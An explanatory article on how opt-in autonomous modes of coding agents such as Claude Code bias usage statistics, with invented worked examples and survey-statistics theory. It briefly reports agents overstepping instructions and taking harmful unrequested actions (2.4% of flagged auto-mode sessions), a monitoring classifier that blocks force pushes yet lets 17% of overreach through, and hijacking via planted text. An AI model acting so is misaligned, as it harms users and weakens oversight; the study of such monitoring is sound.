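# Selection bias in AI agent autonomy figures drawn from opt-in autonomous modes

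## What are opt-in autonomous modes, and what do their logs record?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as reading files and running commands, and using the results to choose the next step. Coding agents, which write and change software, commonly ask the user before doing anything that could cause damage, but their makers offer settings that reduce or remove these requests. An autonomous mode is a setting in which the agent acts without asking the user to approve each action. It is opt-in if it stays off until the user or an administrator switches it on.

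The products automatically send usage records, known as telemetry, to their makers. From these records the makers can compute how long agents run, how often people interrupt them and how many actions go ahead without a human decision. These statistics may not describe how people in general work with agents, because the people who switch on an autonomous mode may differ from those who leave it off, and they may switch it on for only some of their work. Selection bias is the resulting gap between a figure in the observed sample and the same figure in the target population, the users and tasks it is meant to describe. How that gap arises depends on what people opt in to and what the records contain, both of which vary widely between products and even between months.

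### One task under five settings

A developer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to upgrade an outdated library in a web project, repair whatever the upgrade breaks and push the result to the team's shared repository. The agent would have to read the code, edit the file that lists the project's libraries, install the new version, run the tests, change several source files, run the tests again and push.

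According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, Claude Code in Manual mode reads files inside the project without asking, but stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The agent therefore waits for the developer's approval at the first edit, the installation, the test run and so on up to the push. In a less restrictive mode, Claude Code edits files inside the project without asking but still asks before running the tests. In Plan mode, the agent first does research and writes a proposal, and the developer then chooses how closely to supervise the execution.

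After a few identical prompts for the test command, the developer may save an allow-rule to stop them. A rule that allows any command beginning with the Python interpreter removes far more prompts than a rule for one test command, because a Python script can do nearly everything a shell command can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such interpreter rules as practically equivalent to allowing any shell command, and nearly half of active terminal users had created some kind of shell rule by June 2026. A developer with an interpreter rule is still nominally in Manual mode, but most of the upgrade runs without a prompt.

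Claude Code's bypass-permissions setting is an auto-approve mode that lets every action go ahead without a prompt, with a few exceptions. The developer turns it on with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag or an equivalent setting and, on first use in an interactive session, accepts responsibility in a warning dialog. The upgrade then runs from request to push. Claude Code still prompts the user where they have written an explicit rule requiring it, and before it deletes something like the home directory. In the terminal, if nobody answers the deletion prompt within two minutes, Claude Code treats it as refused so that an unattended session can continue. Anthropic recommends the setting only for isolated environments such as containers.

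In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, answers permission prompts in place of the user. Reading and most edits inside the project normally skip it. The installation and the push go to the classifier, which allows both by default. If a colleague has pushed in the meantime, Claude's push fails. If Claude then tries a force push that would overwrite the colleague's work, the classifier blocks it and returns the reason. Claude then looks for another approach, perhaps merging the colleague's changes first. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the manual prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

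Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, flags actions, and a slower stage then checks the flagged actions, writing out its reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, they let 17% through. Both samples come from inside the company and the second is very small, so both rates may differ for outside customers.

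Auto mode's effect on the model and changes to its rules affect any statistic computed from it. Besides removing prompts, the mode pushes the model to keep working where it might have stopped to ask a clarifying question, so some of the extra running time comes from the mode itself, whoever the user is. Anthropic's engineering account lists pushing directly to the main branch among the blocked actions, while the current documentation allows pushes to any branch of the working repository except those whose names mark them as deployment targets. An agent could therefore meet fewer blocks in November than in spring even if no user changed their habits.

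A developer can hand the upgrade to a background agent in the evening and find a pull request, a proposed change awaiting review, in the morning. Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic cites, runs research agents overnight in this way. A background session still has a permission mode, but nobody may be there to answer its requests. In scripted runs, which start in Manual mode by default, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. If a scripted run uses auto mode and the number of blocks reaches the threshold, the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on. The record of such a run can contain no interruptions because of how the run was set up, rather than because the developer trusted the agent.

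Other products have different modes. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, offers Default Approvals, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Bypass Approvals lets every tool call through for the current session, and Autopilot also keeps the agent working until the task is complete, according to *How auto-approve changes the control boundary for coding agents*, a summary of the editor's documentation by the security vendor Cantina. Users can grant approvals for a session, a workspace or their whole account. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has modes called Auto-review and Full Access. A security evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs tested them alongside Claude Code's auto mode and its bypass setting. A figure for "autonomous sessions" may therefore cover sessions with an automatic check on risky actions in one product and sessions with no check in another.

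### What the logs contain

Anthropic's published figures give a fair idea of what its records hold. They include the share of permission prompts that users approve, the share of plans they reject, the rules in their settings files, the mode in which sessions start and how many sessions contain a classifier block. If a log also has a time stamp on every message and action, an analyst can work out turn length, the time from a user's request until the agent stops, and count the interruptions in between. For the library upgrade, the traces would look roughly like this:

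| Setting | Who decides on a shell command | Trace in the log | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | The user, each time | A prompt and an answer | Whether the user read the command |
| Saved allow-rule | The user, once, in advance | An action with no prompt | Whether the user still wants the rule |
| Auto-approve | Nobody | Actions and any interruptions | Whether anyone was watching |
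| Auto mode | The classifier | Actions, blocks, any fallback prompts | What the user would have decided |
| Background agent | Depends on its permission mode | Actions, denials, a finished result | How closely anyone reviewed the result |

Approvals are the easiest log entries to misread, because an approval is weak evidence that a person supervised the action. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's August 2026 count, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The contrast fits Anthropic's explanation that many people click through the small prompts by reflex, though most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands that should be approved. An experiment gives firmer evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6%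 of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, which may have made them careless.

Users may still review an agent's work when it doesn't prompt them for approval. Anthropic's documentation recommends the edit-accepting setting for people who prefer to review changes afterwards, in their editor or by comparing the old and new code. Engineers at Adobe, another Anthropic customer, review finished pull requests from an agent in auto mode. These reviews may not appear in the agent's session log. The log also doesn't record users' reasons, so a developer who stops the agent after ten minutes may have caught a mistake, changed her mind about the library or taken a break.

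In Manual mode, a turn's length, measured from request to stop, includes any time the agent spent waiting for the user to answer a prompt. Unless the analyst subtracts that time, a forty-minute turn may contain only five minutes of work. A single mode label may also not describe a whole session, because users can change mode partway through. Anthropic reports the use of bypass permissions by counting sessions by starting mode, which assigns the whole session to that mode even if the user later switched.

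Some users are missing from the records. Claude Code users can turn telemetry off, and Anthropic's study of harmful actions in real sessions in May and June 2026 included only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. Findings about what agents did in those sessions therefore depend on who chose to share their data as well as who chose the mode.

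Organisations can also collect their own records through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for exporting usage data. *Compare Versions*, a mirror of Claude Code's release notes, mentions events for permission decisions that include the tool's parameters. Anthropic's release notes for 3 November 2026 list the customer's plan, seat type and provider as new fields in the export. A company could use those fields to separate its employees' sessions by account type, but the data would still cover only its own staff.

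### Who makes the choice

Claude Code takes a terminal session's starting mode from the first of these that specifies one: a launch flag, a settings file, or the built-in default. The user may therefore not have chosen the mode for that session. Settings files managed by an administrator override the user's own, and administrators can forbid auto mode or the bypass setting. A project's shared settings file cannot turn on auto mode or the bypass setting, so developers who download someone else's code do not get an autonomous mode with it.

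Opting in can be much easier once a session is running. A keystroke cycles through the available modes. In newer versions, the prompt for a shell command includes an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, and the prompt for approving a plan offers auto mode too. People who type a flag with "dangerously" in its name and people who pick a convenient answer in the middle of a task have both opted in, but they are probably different kinds of users or doing different kinds of work.

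Sometimes the employer, rather than the user, selects the mode. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through managed settings, and Anthropic does the same for its own internal use. These sessions carry the same mode label as those of developers who chose the mode themselves, so an analyst cannot distinguish the two from the label alone.

### How the default changed in 2026

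Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as a research preview on the Team plan. Until then, developers who wanted no interruptions could use the bypass flag. Anthropic told them to enable auto mode with a different flag, or with a toggle in the desktop app and VS Code, and gave administrators a way to disable it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026), however, reported that administrators had to approve the mode before developers could use it. In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) extended the mode to customers on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, who had to set an environment variable to use it. The mode became generally available on 10 July. More people were therefore able to opt in as the opt-in months went on.

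On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. *PSA* (Hall, 2026), a notice on the news site 9to5Mac, reported that the change was in force that day. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. The mode stayed optional for Enterprise and API customers and on the cloud platforms, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

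That exception lasted about six weeks. According to Anthropic's release notes for 28 September, auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. Enterprise and API users who haven't set a starting mode now begin in auto mode if they have version 2.1.283 or later and a model that supports it. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still begin in Manual mode, as do scripted runs in recent versions. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organisations' default changed.

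14 August is only an approximate dividing line, because developers on old versions of Claude Code kept the old default after that date. Before the default changed, auto-mode sessions on individual plans came from people who had turned the mode on. Afterwards, they also come from people who never touched the setting, and Manual sessions increasingly come from people who deliberately kept or restored the prompts. July and September averages for "auto mode users" therefore describe differently chosen groups, and they could differ even if no individual had changed how they work.

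## How does opting in distort an average?

An average over opted-in sessions is correct for those sessions but goes wrong when someone uses it to describe other sessions as well. Epidemiologists have the same problem with volunteers for health studies, as Buitrago-Garcia, Salanti and Low explain in *Studies of prevalence* (2022). The size of the selection bias depends on which population the average is meant to describe. Suppose that 79% of the sessions developers ran in an autonomous mode last month succeeded. That figure has no selection bias as a record of those sessions, but it may be far too high as a forecast for a manager who plans to switch the mode on for a whole department.

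Opting in biases an average only when whatever leads people to opt in is also related to the outcome. *Quantifying and adjusting for selection biases*, a study of a Norwegian cohort of parents and children, distinguishes a representative sample from a representative estimate. If the developers who opt in were younger than the rest, but age made no difference to how well the agent worked, their success rate would still hold for everyone.

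### Three kinds of figure

Some figures come only from autonomous sessions. In its study of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic found that 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Sessions that stayed in Manual mode are excluded from the 2.4%, so the figure depends on who switched auto mode on and what they used it for.

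Other figures give the share of all sessions that are autonomous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. In the company's August count, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass-permissions mode. These figures measure opting in itself, so developers who never touch the setting are included in the total and correctly lower the share. Any selection bias has to come from somewhere else, such as who uses Claude Code at all or which accounts the analysts included.

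Shares also depend on whether the analyst counts users or sessions. The same August article reports that 62% of users had at some point used bypass permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That definition is looser than starting a session in bypass mode, and counting people who have ever done something also gives a higher figure than counting the sessions in which they did it. A few heavy users can also make a share of sessions unrepresentative of the typical user.

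It is harder to tell whether opting in distorts the extreme percentiles of run length. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. Anthropic computed the percentile from all interactive use, regardless of mode. But the longest turns may still come disproportionately from autonomous modes, because a developer in Manual mode has to keep answering prompts to get through a long task. Anthropic notes that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

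Invented numbers show how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 turns run under auto-approve, and 1 in 250 of those last more than 45 minutes, compared with 1 in 4,000 of the rest. That makes 80 long turns under auto-approve and 20 elsewhere. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes, and four-fifths of the turns beyond it come from a mode that accounts for a fifth of use. If auto-approve spread to 40,000 of the turns, the number of long turns would rise from 100 to 175. The percentile would rise even though turns within each mode had not become longer. The real split may be less lopsided, because if the clock keeps running while Claude waits for an answer, some of the longest turns could come from Manual users who had left their desks.

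### An invented example

The distortion is easiest to see in a figure computed only on autonomous sessions. Imagine a coding agent with an opt-in autonomous mode. Experts make up 20% of its users and everyone else 80%, and all users run the same number of sessions. Half of everyone's tasks are easy and half are hard. Experts switch the mode on for 80% of their easy tasks and 20% of their hard ones. The others are more cautious and use it for 18% of easy tasks and 2% of hard ones. A session counts as a success if the agent completes the task correctly and the user never has to step in. For 10,000 sessions, the numbers work out like this:

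| Sessions | All | Run in the mode | Success rate in the mode | Successes in the log | Successes if all ran in the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, easy tasks | 1,000 | 800 | 95% | 760 | 950 |
| Experts, hard tasks | 1,000 | 200 | 65% | 130 | 650 |
| Others, easy tasks | 4,000 | 720 | 70% | 504 | 2,800 |
| Others, hard tasks | 4,000 | 80 | 30% | 24 | 1,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,800 | | 1,418 | 5,600 |

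The log contains 1,418 successes in 1,800 sessions, or 79%. If every session had run in autonomous mode, the rate would have been 56%. The gap comes from who opts in and for which tasks, not from misreporting. Experts are a fifth of the users but supply more than half of the logged sessions, and 84% of the logged tasks are easy. Hard tasks from non-experts make up 40% of all the work but only 4% of the log.

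Both user selection and task selection raise the logged success rate. Suppose the choice of mode depended only on the user, with experts switching on autonomous mode for half of their sessions and other users for a tenth, whatever the task. The log would still contain 1,800 sessions, but their success rate would be 67%. User selection alone adds about 11 points to the true 56%, and task selection adds another 12. The split depends slightly on which effect is measured first. If the choice depended only on the task, with each kind of task keeping its overall opt-in rate, the success rate would be 69%, 13 points above the true rate.

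Controlling for a single variable, such as expertise, leaves much of the bias in place. An analyst who looked only at experts would find a success rate of 89% in the autonomous-mode log, compared with 80% across all expert sessions, because experts also keep their hard tasks out of the mode. For non-experts, the log would show a rate of 66%, compared with a true rate of 50%.

The share of autonomous sessions also depends on how many sessions each user runs. In the example, everyone runs the same number, so the share is 18% whether the analyst averages over sessions or over users. If each expert ran four times as many sessions as each other user, and everyone still used the mode at the same rate, 30% of sessions would be autonomous, while the average user would still use the mode 18% of the time.

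### The gap as a covariance

A short piece of algebra gives the size of the gap in any such log. Let S equal 1 for a session whose user switched the mode on and 0 for every other session. Let Y be the outcome that the session would have in the mode, whether or not it actually ran there. Multiplying Y by S keeps the outcomes of the opted-in sessions and turns the rest into zeros. Dividing the mean of that product by the share of sessions that opted in gives the average in the log:

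E(Y | S = 1) = E(YS) / P(S = 1)

The covariance of Y and S is a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. By definition it equals the mean of their product minus the product of their means, and the mean of S is simply the opt-in share:

Cov(Y, S) = E(YS) − E(Y) × P(S = 1)

Subtracting the overall mean E(Y) from both sides of the first equation, and then substituting the covariance, gives

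E(Y | S = 1) − E(Y) = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1)

In the example, E(YS) is 0.1418 and the product of the means is 0.56 × 0.18, or 0.1008, so the covariance is 0.041. Dividing the covariance by 0.18 gives 0.228, which is the gap of about 23 percentage points between the opt-in average (79%) and the overall average (56%).

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived the same identity for any set of records and stressed that it is exact and needs no assumption about how the records came to exist. The recorded values must still be correct. The sign of the covariance gives the direction of the bias, which can differ between outcomes in the same log. If developers used the mode only for long, tedious and error-prone jobs, its log would overstate how long agents typically run and understate how often they succeed.

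The gap also equals the share of sessions outside the log multiplied by the difference between the sessions inside and outside. In the example, 82% of sessions stayed out of the mode and would have had a success rate of 51% in it. Multiplying the 28-point difference by 0.82 gives the same 23 points. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, used this form for people without Internet access and warned that as access spreads, the excluded share shrinks, but the people still excluded may differ more and more from everyone else. Developers who restore the prompts after auto mode has become the default could similarly be a small but unusual group.

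Changing the default also changes the average. If the agent in the example started every session in autonomous mode and nobody switched the mode off, the logged success rate would drop from 79% to 56% even though the agent was no worse.

### Why more data does not help

The identity does not include the number of sessions. A log of 10,000 opted-in sessions from the example would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 80%, if the sessions are independent. A million sessions would narrow the interval to less than 0.2 percentage points wide, but it would still be centred near 79% rather than the true value of 56%. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling in the 2024 US presidential election, gives the general rule that the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size when the share of the population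 that responds and the correlation between responding and the answer both stay fixed. Under those conditions, a log a hundred times larger would miss the true value by ten times as many standard errors.

Meng split the gap into a product of three terms, where f is the share of the population that the records cover:

gap = correlation of Y and S × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation of Y

In the example, this is 0.215 × 2.13 × 0.496. The formula also implies that a random sample of about five sessions, each run in the mode, would estimate the average for all sessions with the same mean squared error as the whole log, no matter how many sessions the log held.

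That result depends on a fairly large invented correlation, but much smaller ones can also distort an average. From a large survey on the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. He calculated that, with a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The share of the population covered matters more than the number of respondents. About 170,000 people filled in a Dutch opt-in survey in 2006, but they were only 1.3% of the adult population. Bethlehem calculated that the survey's largest possible bias was 13 times that of a much smaller random-sample survey with a 70% response rate, though the actual bias could have been far smaller.

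Anthropic analysed millions of interactions for its February study. A sample that large makes chance error tiny but does not reduce selection bias. An analyst also cannot estimate the correlation from the log of autonomous sessions alone, because S equals 1 for every session in it. Any correction has to use information or assumptions from outside that log.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended a very large COVID-19 survey against criticism based on Meng's correlation. They objected that the measure applies only to estimating a single population value and makes no allowance for measurement error. Both objections also apply to agent logs. For instance, an automated grader may record a failed session as a success, and the identity would not reveal the mistake. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) argued about the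 same survey that comparisons within a biased dataset can be more reliable than its averages. In a trend, selection bias cancels out if it shifts the average by the same amount at both dates. That is a strong assumption for 2026, when Anthropic first opened auto mode to more customers and then made it the default.

The identity applies directly to the share of turns longer than 45 minutes, because that share is an average of zeros and ones. Analysts can use such shares to work out the effect of opting in on a percentile. The single longest run in a log is a maximum, and Meng noted in 2018 that defining an equivalent measure for maxima was still an open problem.

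### Five filters in a row

Switching the mode on is only one of the points at which sessions drop out. Before a success rate for an autonomous mode appears in print, a session has usually passed five filters:

1. Somebody has to use the product. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019), in *TED-On*, a framework for errors in online behavioural data, point out that the chosen platform acts as the list from which the sample comes. Even complete records of Claude Code amount to a census of Claude Code users. They leave out developers who use another agent or none.
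2. The user has to stay. Someone who gave up after the agent broke a project contributes no later sessions, and the remaining users may be those for whom it worked. This is survivorship bias, and it matters most for figures that compare new users with experienced ones.
3. The user, or an administrator, has to enable the mode. Some people can't, because their employer forbids it or their plan lacks it, and others could but don't. Bethlehem treats the exclusion of people who cannot take part, which survey researchers call under-coverage, separately from self-selection among those who can.
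4. The user has to choose the mode for this particular task. In the example, this filter keeps nearly all of the non-experts' hard tasks out of the log.
5. The session has to enter the published data. Anthropic's curve of auto-approve use by experience covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Its analysis of agents that customers build on its models leaves out groups of similar actions that come from too few customers. That analysis also samples individual actions, so a deployment that takes hundreds of small steps counts for more than one that finishes in three.

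The covariance identity applies to all five filters together if S marks the sessions that passed every one. The third and fourth filters, enabling auto-approve and choosing it for a task, don't bias the share of sessions in auto-approve, because they are what that share measures. The other three filters can still bias it.

Different filters can bias an average in opposite directions. Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues note that hospital staff who feared they had been exposed to the coronavirus might have been more eager to take a test, which would raise the measured infection rate. Low-paid staff at higher risk might also have stayed away, which would lower it. Anthropic's 2.4% may also reflect opposing biases. If the developers who turned on auto mode were careful, their habits would lower the rate of harmful actions. But the study looked only at sessions that a safety system had flagged, which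 probably raised the rate well above that of ordinary auto mode sessions. The net direction of the bias is hard to guess from the final percentage.

For studies of how common a disease is, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues recommend an existing reporting guideline under which researchers state how many people remained at each stage and why the others dropped out. Anthropic's August article gives the percentages of flagged sessions that contained serious harm, but not how many sessions were flagged or what share of accounts had agreed to data use. With those figures, readers could at least see how much of the original population each filter removed.

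## Which users do the figures overrepresent?

In the invented example, experts ran half of their sessions in autonomous mode and everyone else ran a tenth of theirs. Those numbers reflect a common assumption that the people who let agents work unprompted are mostly skilled developers who don't mind risk. A trait biases the figures only if it is linked to both opting in and the outcome. The evidence linking expertise to the outcome is much better than the evidence linking it to opting in. Both links are mostly guesswork for risk tolerance.

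### Expertise

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session.

Claude rated the users' expertise by reading the transcripts, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script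 must enforce. Someone with a thousand past sessions may also be a novice at today's task, so the finding can't simply be combined with Anthropic's February result that auto-approve use rises with the number of sessions.

Experts also do different work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the task's estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt. Four steps separate novices from experts, so if the 9% compounds, an expert would get about 41% more actions per prompt than a novice on comparable work. The raw gap, without these controls, is 140%. A log that overrepresents experts also overrepresents their tasks, so the raw gap is the better guide to how far the log's average could be off. The adjusted gap matters to an analyst who has already matched the tasks.

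Both numbers depend on a rating that may be partly circular. A long, precise brief looks expert and also gives the agent more to do, even if the user pasted it from a colleague's ticket. The rater could also have given higher marks to sessions that went well. Anthropic found that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions and that their ratings varied with the telemetry in the expected directions. But both models could make the same mistake, and Anthropic considers many sessions too long and complex for human labels to settle whether the ratings are correct.

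Actions per prompt are also a poor indicator of permission mode. A developer in Manual mode who approves twelve commands one by one has sent only one prompt. Long chains of actions don't come only from experts, either. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Someone who leaves the planning to Claude because she doesn't know how to proceed could produce a log that looks very autonomous.

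For success rates, a shortage of novices matters more than a surplus of experts. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. After adjustment, 15% of novice sessions met that standard, against 28–33% of sessions at intermediate level and above, so replacing intermediate users with experts would barely change the average. But if novices ran half of all sessions and none of the logged ones, and everyone else succeeded 30% of the time, the logged success rate would be 30% when the true rate was 22.5%. Adjusting by job title would not correct much of this bias, because among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

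Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and found that those with more years of work experience accepted the agent's edits at a higher rate. The rate was about 6% higher, relative to the mean, for each standard deviation of experience, according to *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a summary on Cursor's own blog. A newsletter summary, RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, gives the standard deviation as 6.6 years and reports that the relationship held after controlling for role, sector and seniority. With the older autocomplete feature, junior developers accepted more than senior ones.

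The difference is small, about 12% for an extra thirteen years of experience. It also concerns accepting edits that users have had the chance to read, whereas users of auto-approve consent before the edit exists. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may handle agents better, feel surer of their ability to judge the code, or bring better-defined tasks. But someone who is good at judging code might equally keep the prompts on, since checking takes her little effort.

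Outside programming, the evidence concerns who uses agents at all. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that developers build for agents, cites research finding that people used Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. It also cites studies of Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity that found more use in countries with higher GDP per capita, and cautions that this literature concentrates on American platforms. Well-paid knowledge workers are therefore probably overrepresented, compared with the general public, before anyone changes a permission setting. Their tasks may still be varied. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yang and colleagues that early users of a general-purpose browser agent applied it to shopping, travel, learning and careers as well as work.

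### Heavy users

The clearest imbalance is in how much people use agents. Johnston and colleagues studied OpenAI's records for Codex and ChatGPT. Of the people with personal accounts who used either product in a 28-day period up to June 2026, fewer than 1% used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens, the units in which a model's text is counted. In organisations outside OpenAI, 17.3% of users used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens. These shares imply that Codex generated at least 20 times as much text per Codex user as ChatGPT did per active user on personal accounts, and about ten times as much in organisations. Part of the difference arises because an agent that writes and tests software generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question. Johnston and colleagues attribute the pattern both to more intensive users taking up Codex and to the deeper uses that agents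 allow.

An average over tokens can therefore be very different from an average over people. Among engineers with organisational accounts, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but its average share per engineer was only 26.8%. For legal staff, the two figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. The 88.3% figure is accurate, but many of the engineers it covers hadn't used Codex at all.

Samples of sessions also overrepresent heavy users, though less strongly. Anthropic's expertise study averaged only 1.7 sessions per person, so few people can have contributed many, but frequent users were still more likely to be included.

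Users who run several agents at once also carry more weight in any total of autonomous running time, because a person supervising five agents contributes five streams of it. In one week in June, 63.9% of individual Codex users and 67.4% of organisational users never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI employees, the share was only 10.7%, and 28.6% had five or more agents working at once at some point. Johnston and colleagues state that OpenAI's staff are not representative of today's typical organisation, since they know the models well and face no usage limits.

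The mix of users is also changing. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and growth was fastest among people who weren't developers. Any overrepresentation of programmers in the early logs has probably been shrinking, and that shift alone will change an average computed across those months.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combined records on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with their AI usage telemetry. It estimated cumulative increases in coding activity of 140% for interactive agents and 180% for autonomous ones. These are effects on developers who adopted the tools, and those who didn't might gain less.

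### Risk tolerance or prompt fatigue?

A log doesn't record how a user feels about risk. Testing the claim directly would require measuring risk tolerance separately, perhaps with a questionnaire or paid gambles, and then seeing which participants switched on an autonomous mode. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured something related in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 people in the United States from an online panel and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Whenever the assistant wanted to share a piece of data with a tool, participants could always allow it, allow it once, refuse it once or always refuse it. Always allowing resembles auto-approve because it removes later requests.

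Participants under 25 chose "always" for 35.0% of requests, compared with 25.5% for those over 55. People who were more familiar with AI tools also chose it more often, while people with more education granted fewer permissions. If people make the same choices with coding agents, logs from opt-in modes will overrepresent younger users who are familiar with AI. These users aren't necessarily more tolerant of risk, because familiarity may make people careless or give them a better idea of what can go wrong. The survey's closest measure of caution was concern for privacy, and its results were mixed. The most concerned participants chose "never" more often, but those with medium concern chose "always" less often than those with high concern. The participants also had nothing real at stake, and Wu and colleagues had asked them about privacy beforehand, partly to make them careful.

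Participants' choice of "always" depended more on the subject of the request than on their age. They chose it for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance, a gap of 33 points, while the youngest and oldest groups differed by fewer than ten points. This seems inconsistent with the idea that people who opt in are a fixed type of bold user.

Some people choose an autonomous mode because they are cautious. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at several of Anthropic's customers. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving prompts, but the company thought skipping permissions was too dangerous to allow. One engineer there had started building his own automatic checker before auto mode existed. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, wanted the speed of bypass mode without the risk that malicious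 text in a file or web page would hijack the agent. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so the interviews show that such users exist but not how common they are. If there are many of them, bypass mode logs could overrepresent bold users, while auto mode logs could overrepresent careful ones.

Prompt fatigue could also explain why users opt in, whatever their personality. A developer who has approved the same test command thirty times may switch the prompts off just to get on with her work. Anthropic's main evidence for this is that users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. People who were indifferent to risk would presumably approve the plans too. But the plans may come disproportionately from users who like to check things in advance, and rejecting a plan can be just a way of asking for changes.

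The 97% approval rate for prompts also comes from a selected group. Sessions in bypass mode generate hardly any prompts, so the approvals come mostly from people who left the prompts on. These people are presumably more careful than average, yet they still approve nearly everything, which supports the fatigue explanation, although most of what they approve is probably harmless.

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused a dangerous command less often the more prompts they had already answered, which is consistent with fatigue. But the article doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it appeared after a fixed time, for example, the testers who had already answered fifty prompts would have been the fastest clickers, and some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

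Saved rules are the best sign that ordinary users cut down on permission prompts. Nearly all the terminal users who had written a shell rule by June 2026 had a very broad one. Of active users, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had an interpreter rule. By Anthropic's count, the share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. People's appetite for risk doesn't change that fast, but saved rules accumulate, because a user who loses patience once stays in the count until she deletes the rule. Newcomers with looser habits could also push up the share.

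The two explanations predict different biases. If users opt in out of fatigue, the logs would overrepresent heavy users and people with long tasks full of commands, because they see the most prompts. The logs would then overstate how much typical users run agents, though the people who opted in need not be unusually bold. If bold users are also more likely to opt in, the logs would understate how often other people would want to step in. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by checking its records for whether users tend to switch modes just after a burst of prompts.

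### How unusual is opting in?

By Anthropic's August count, 62% of users had loosened the prompts at least once. Only 38% of users are outside this group, which limits how unrepresentative it can be.

Suppose experts are 20 percentage points more common inside a group than outside it. Among the 62% of users, experts would be overrepresented by 7.6 points (0.38 × 20) compared with all users. Among the quarter of sessions that start in bypass mode, the gap would be 15 points compared with all sessions. Among the fewer than 1% of individual OpenAI users who had tried Codex, it would be almost 20 points.

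The difference is unlikely to stay at 20 points across such groups. Clicking "don't ask again" once takes no commitment, and people who do it may be much like everyone else. Starting every session in bypass mode takes more, and people who do it could be further from the average in expertise, workload or both. A quarter of sessions also does not mean a quarter of users, since a small group of heavy users could account for most of those sessions.

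### Users whose employer decided

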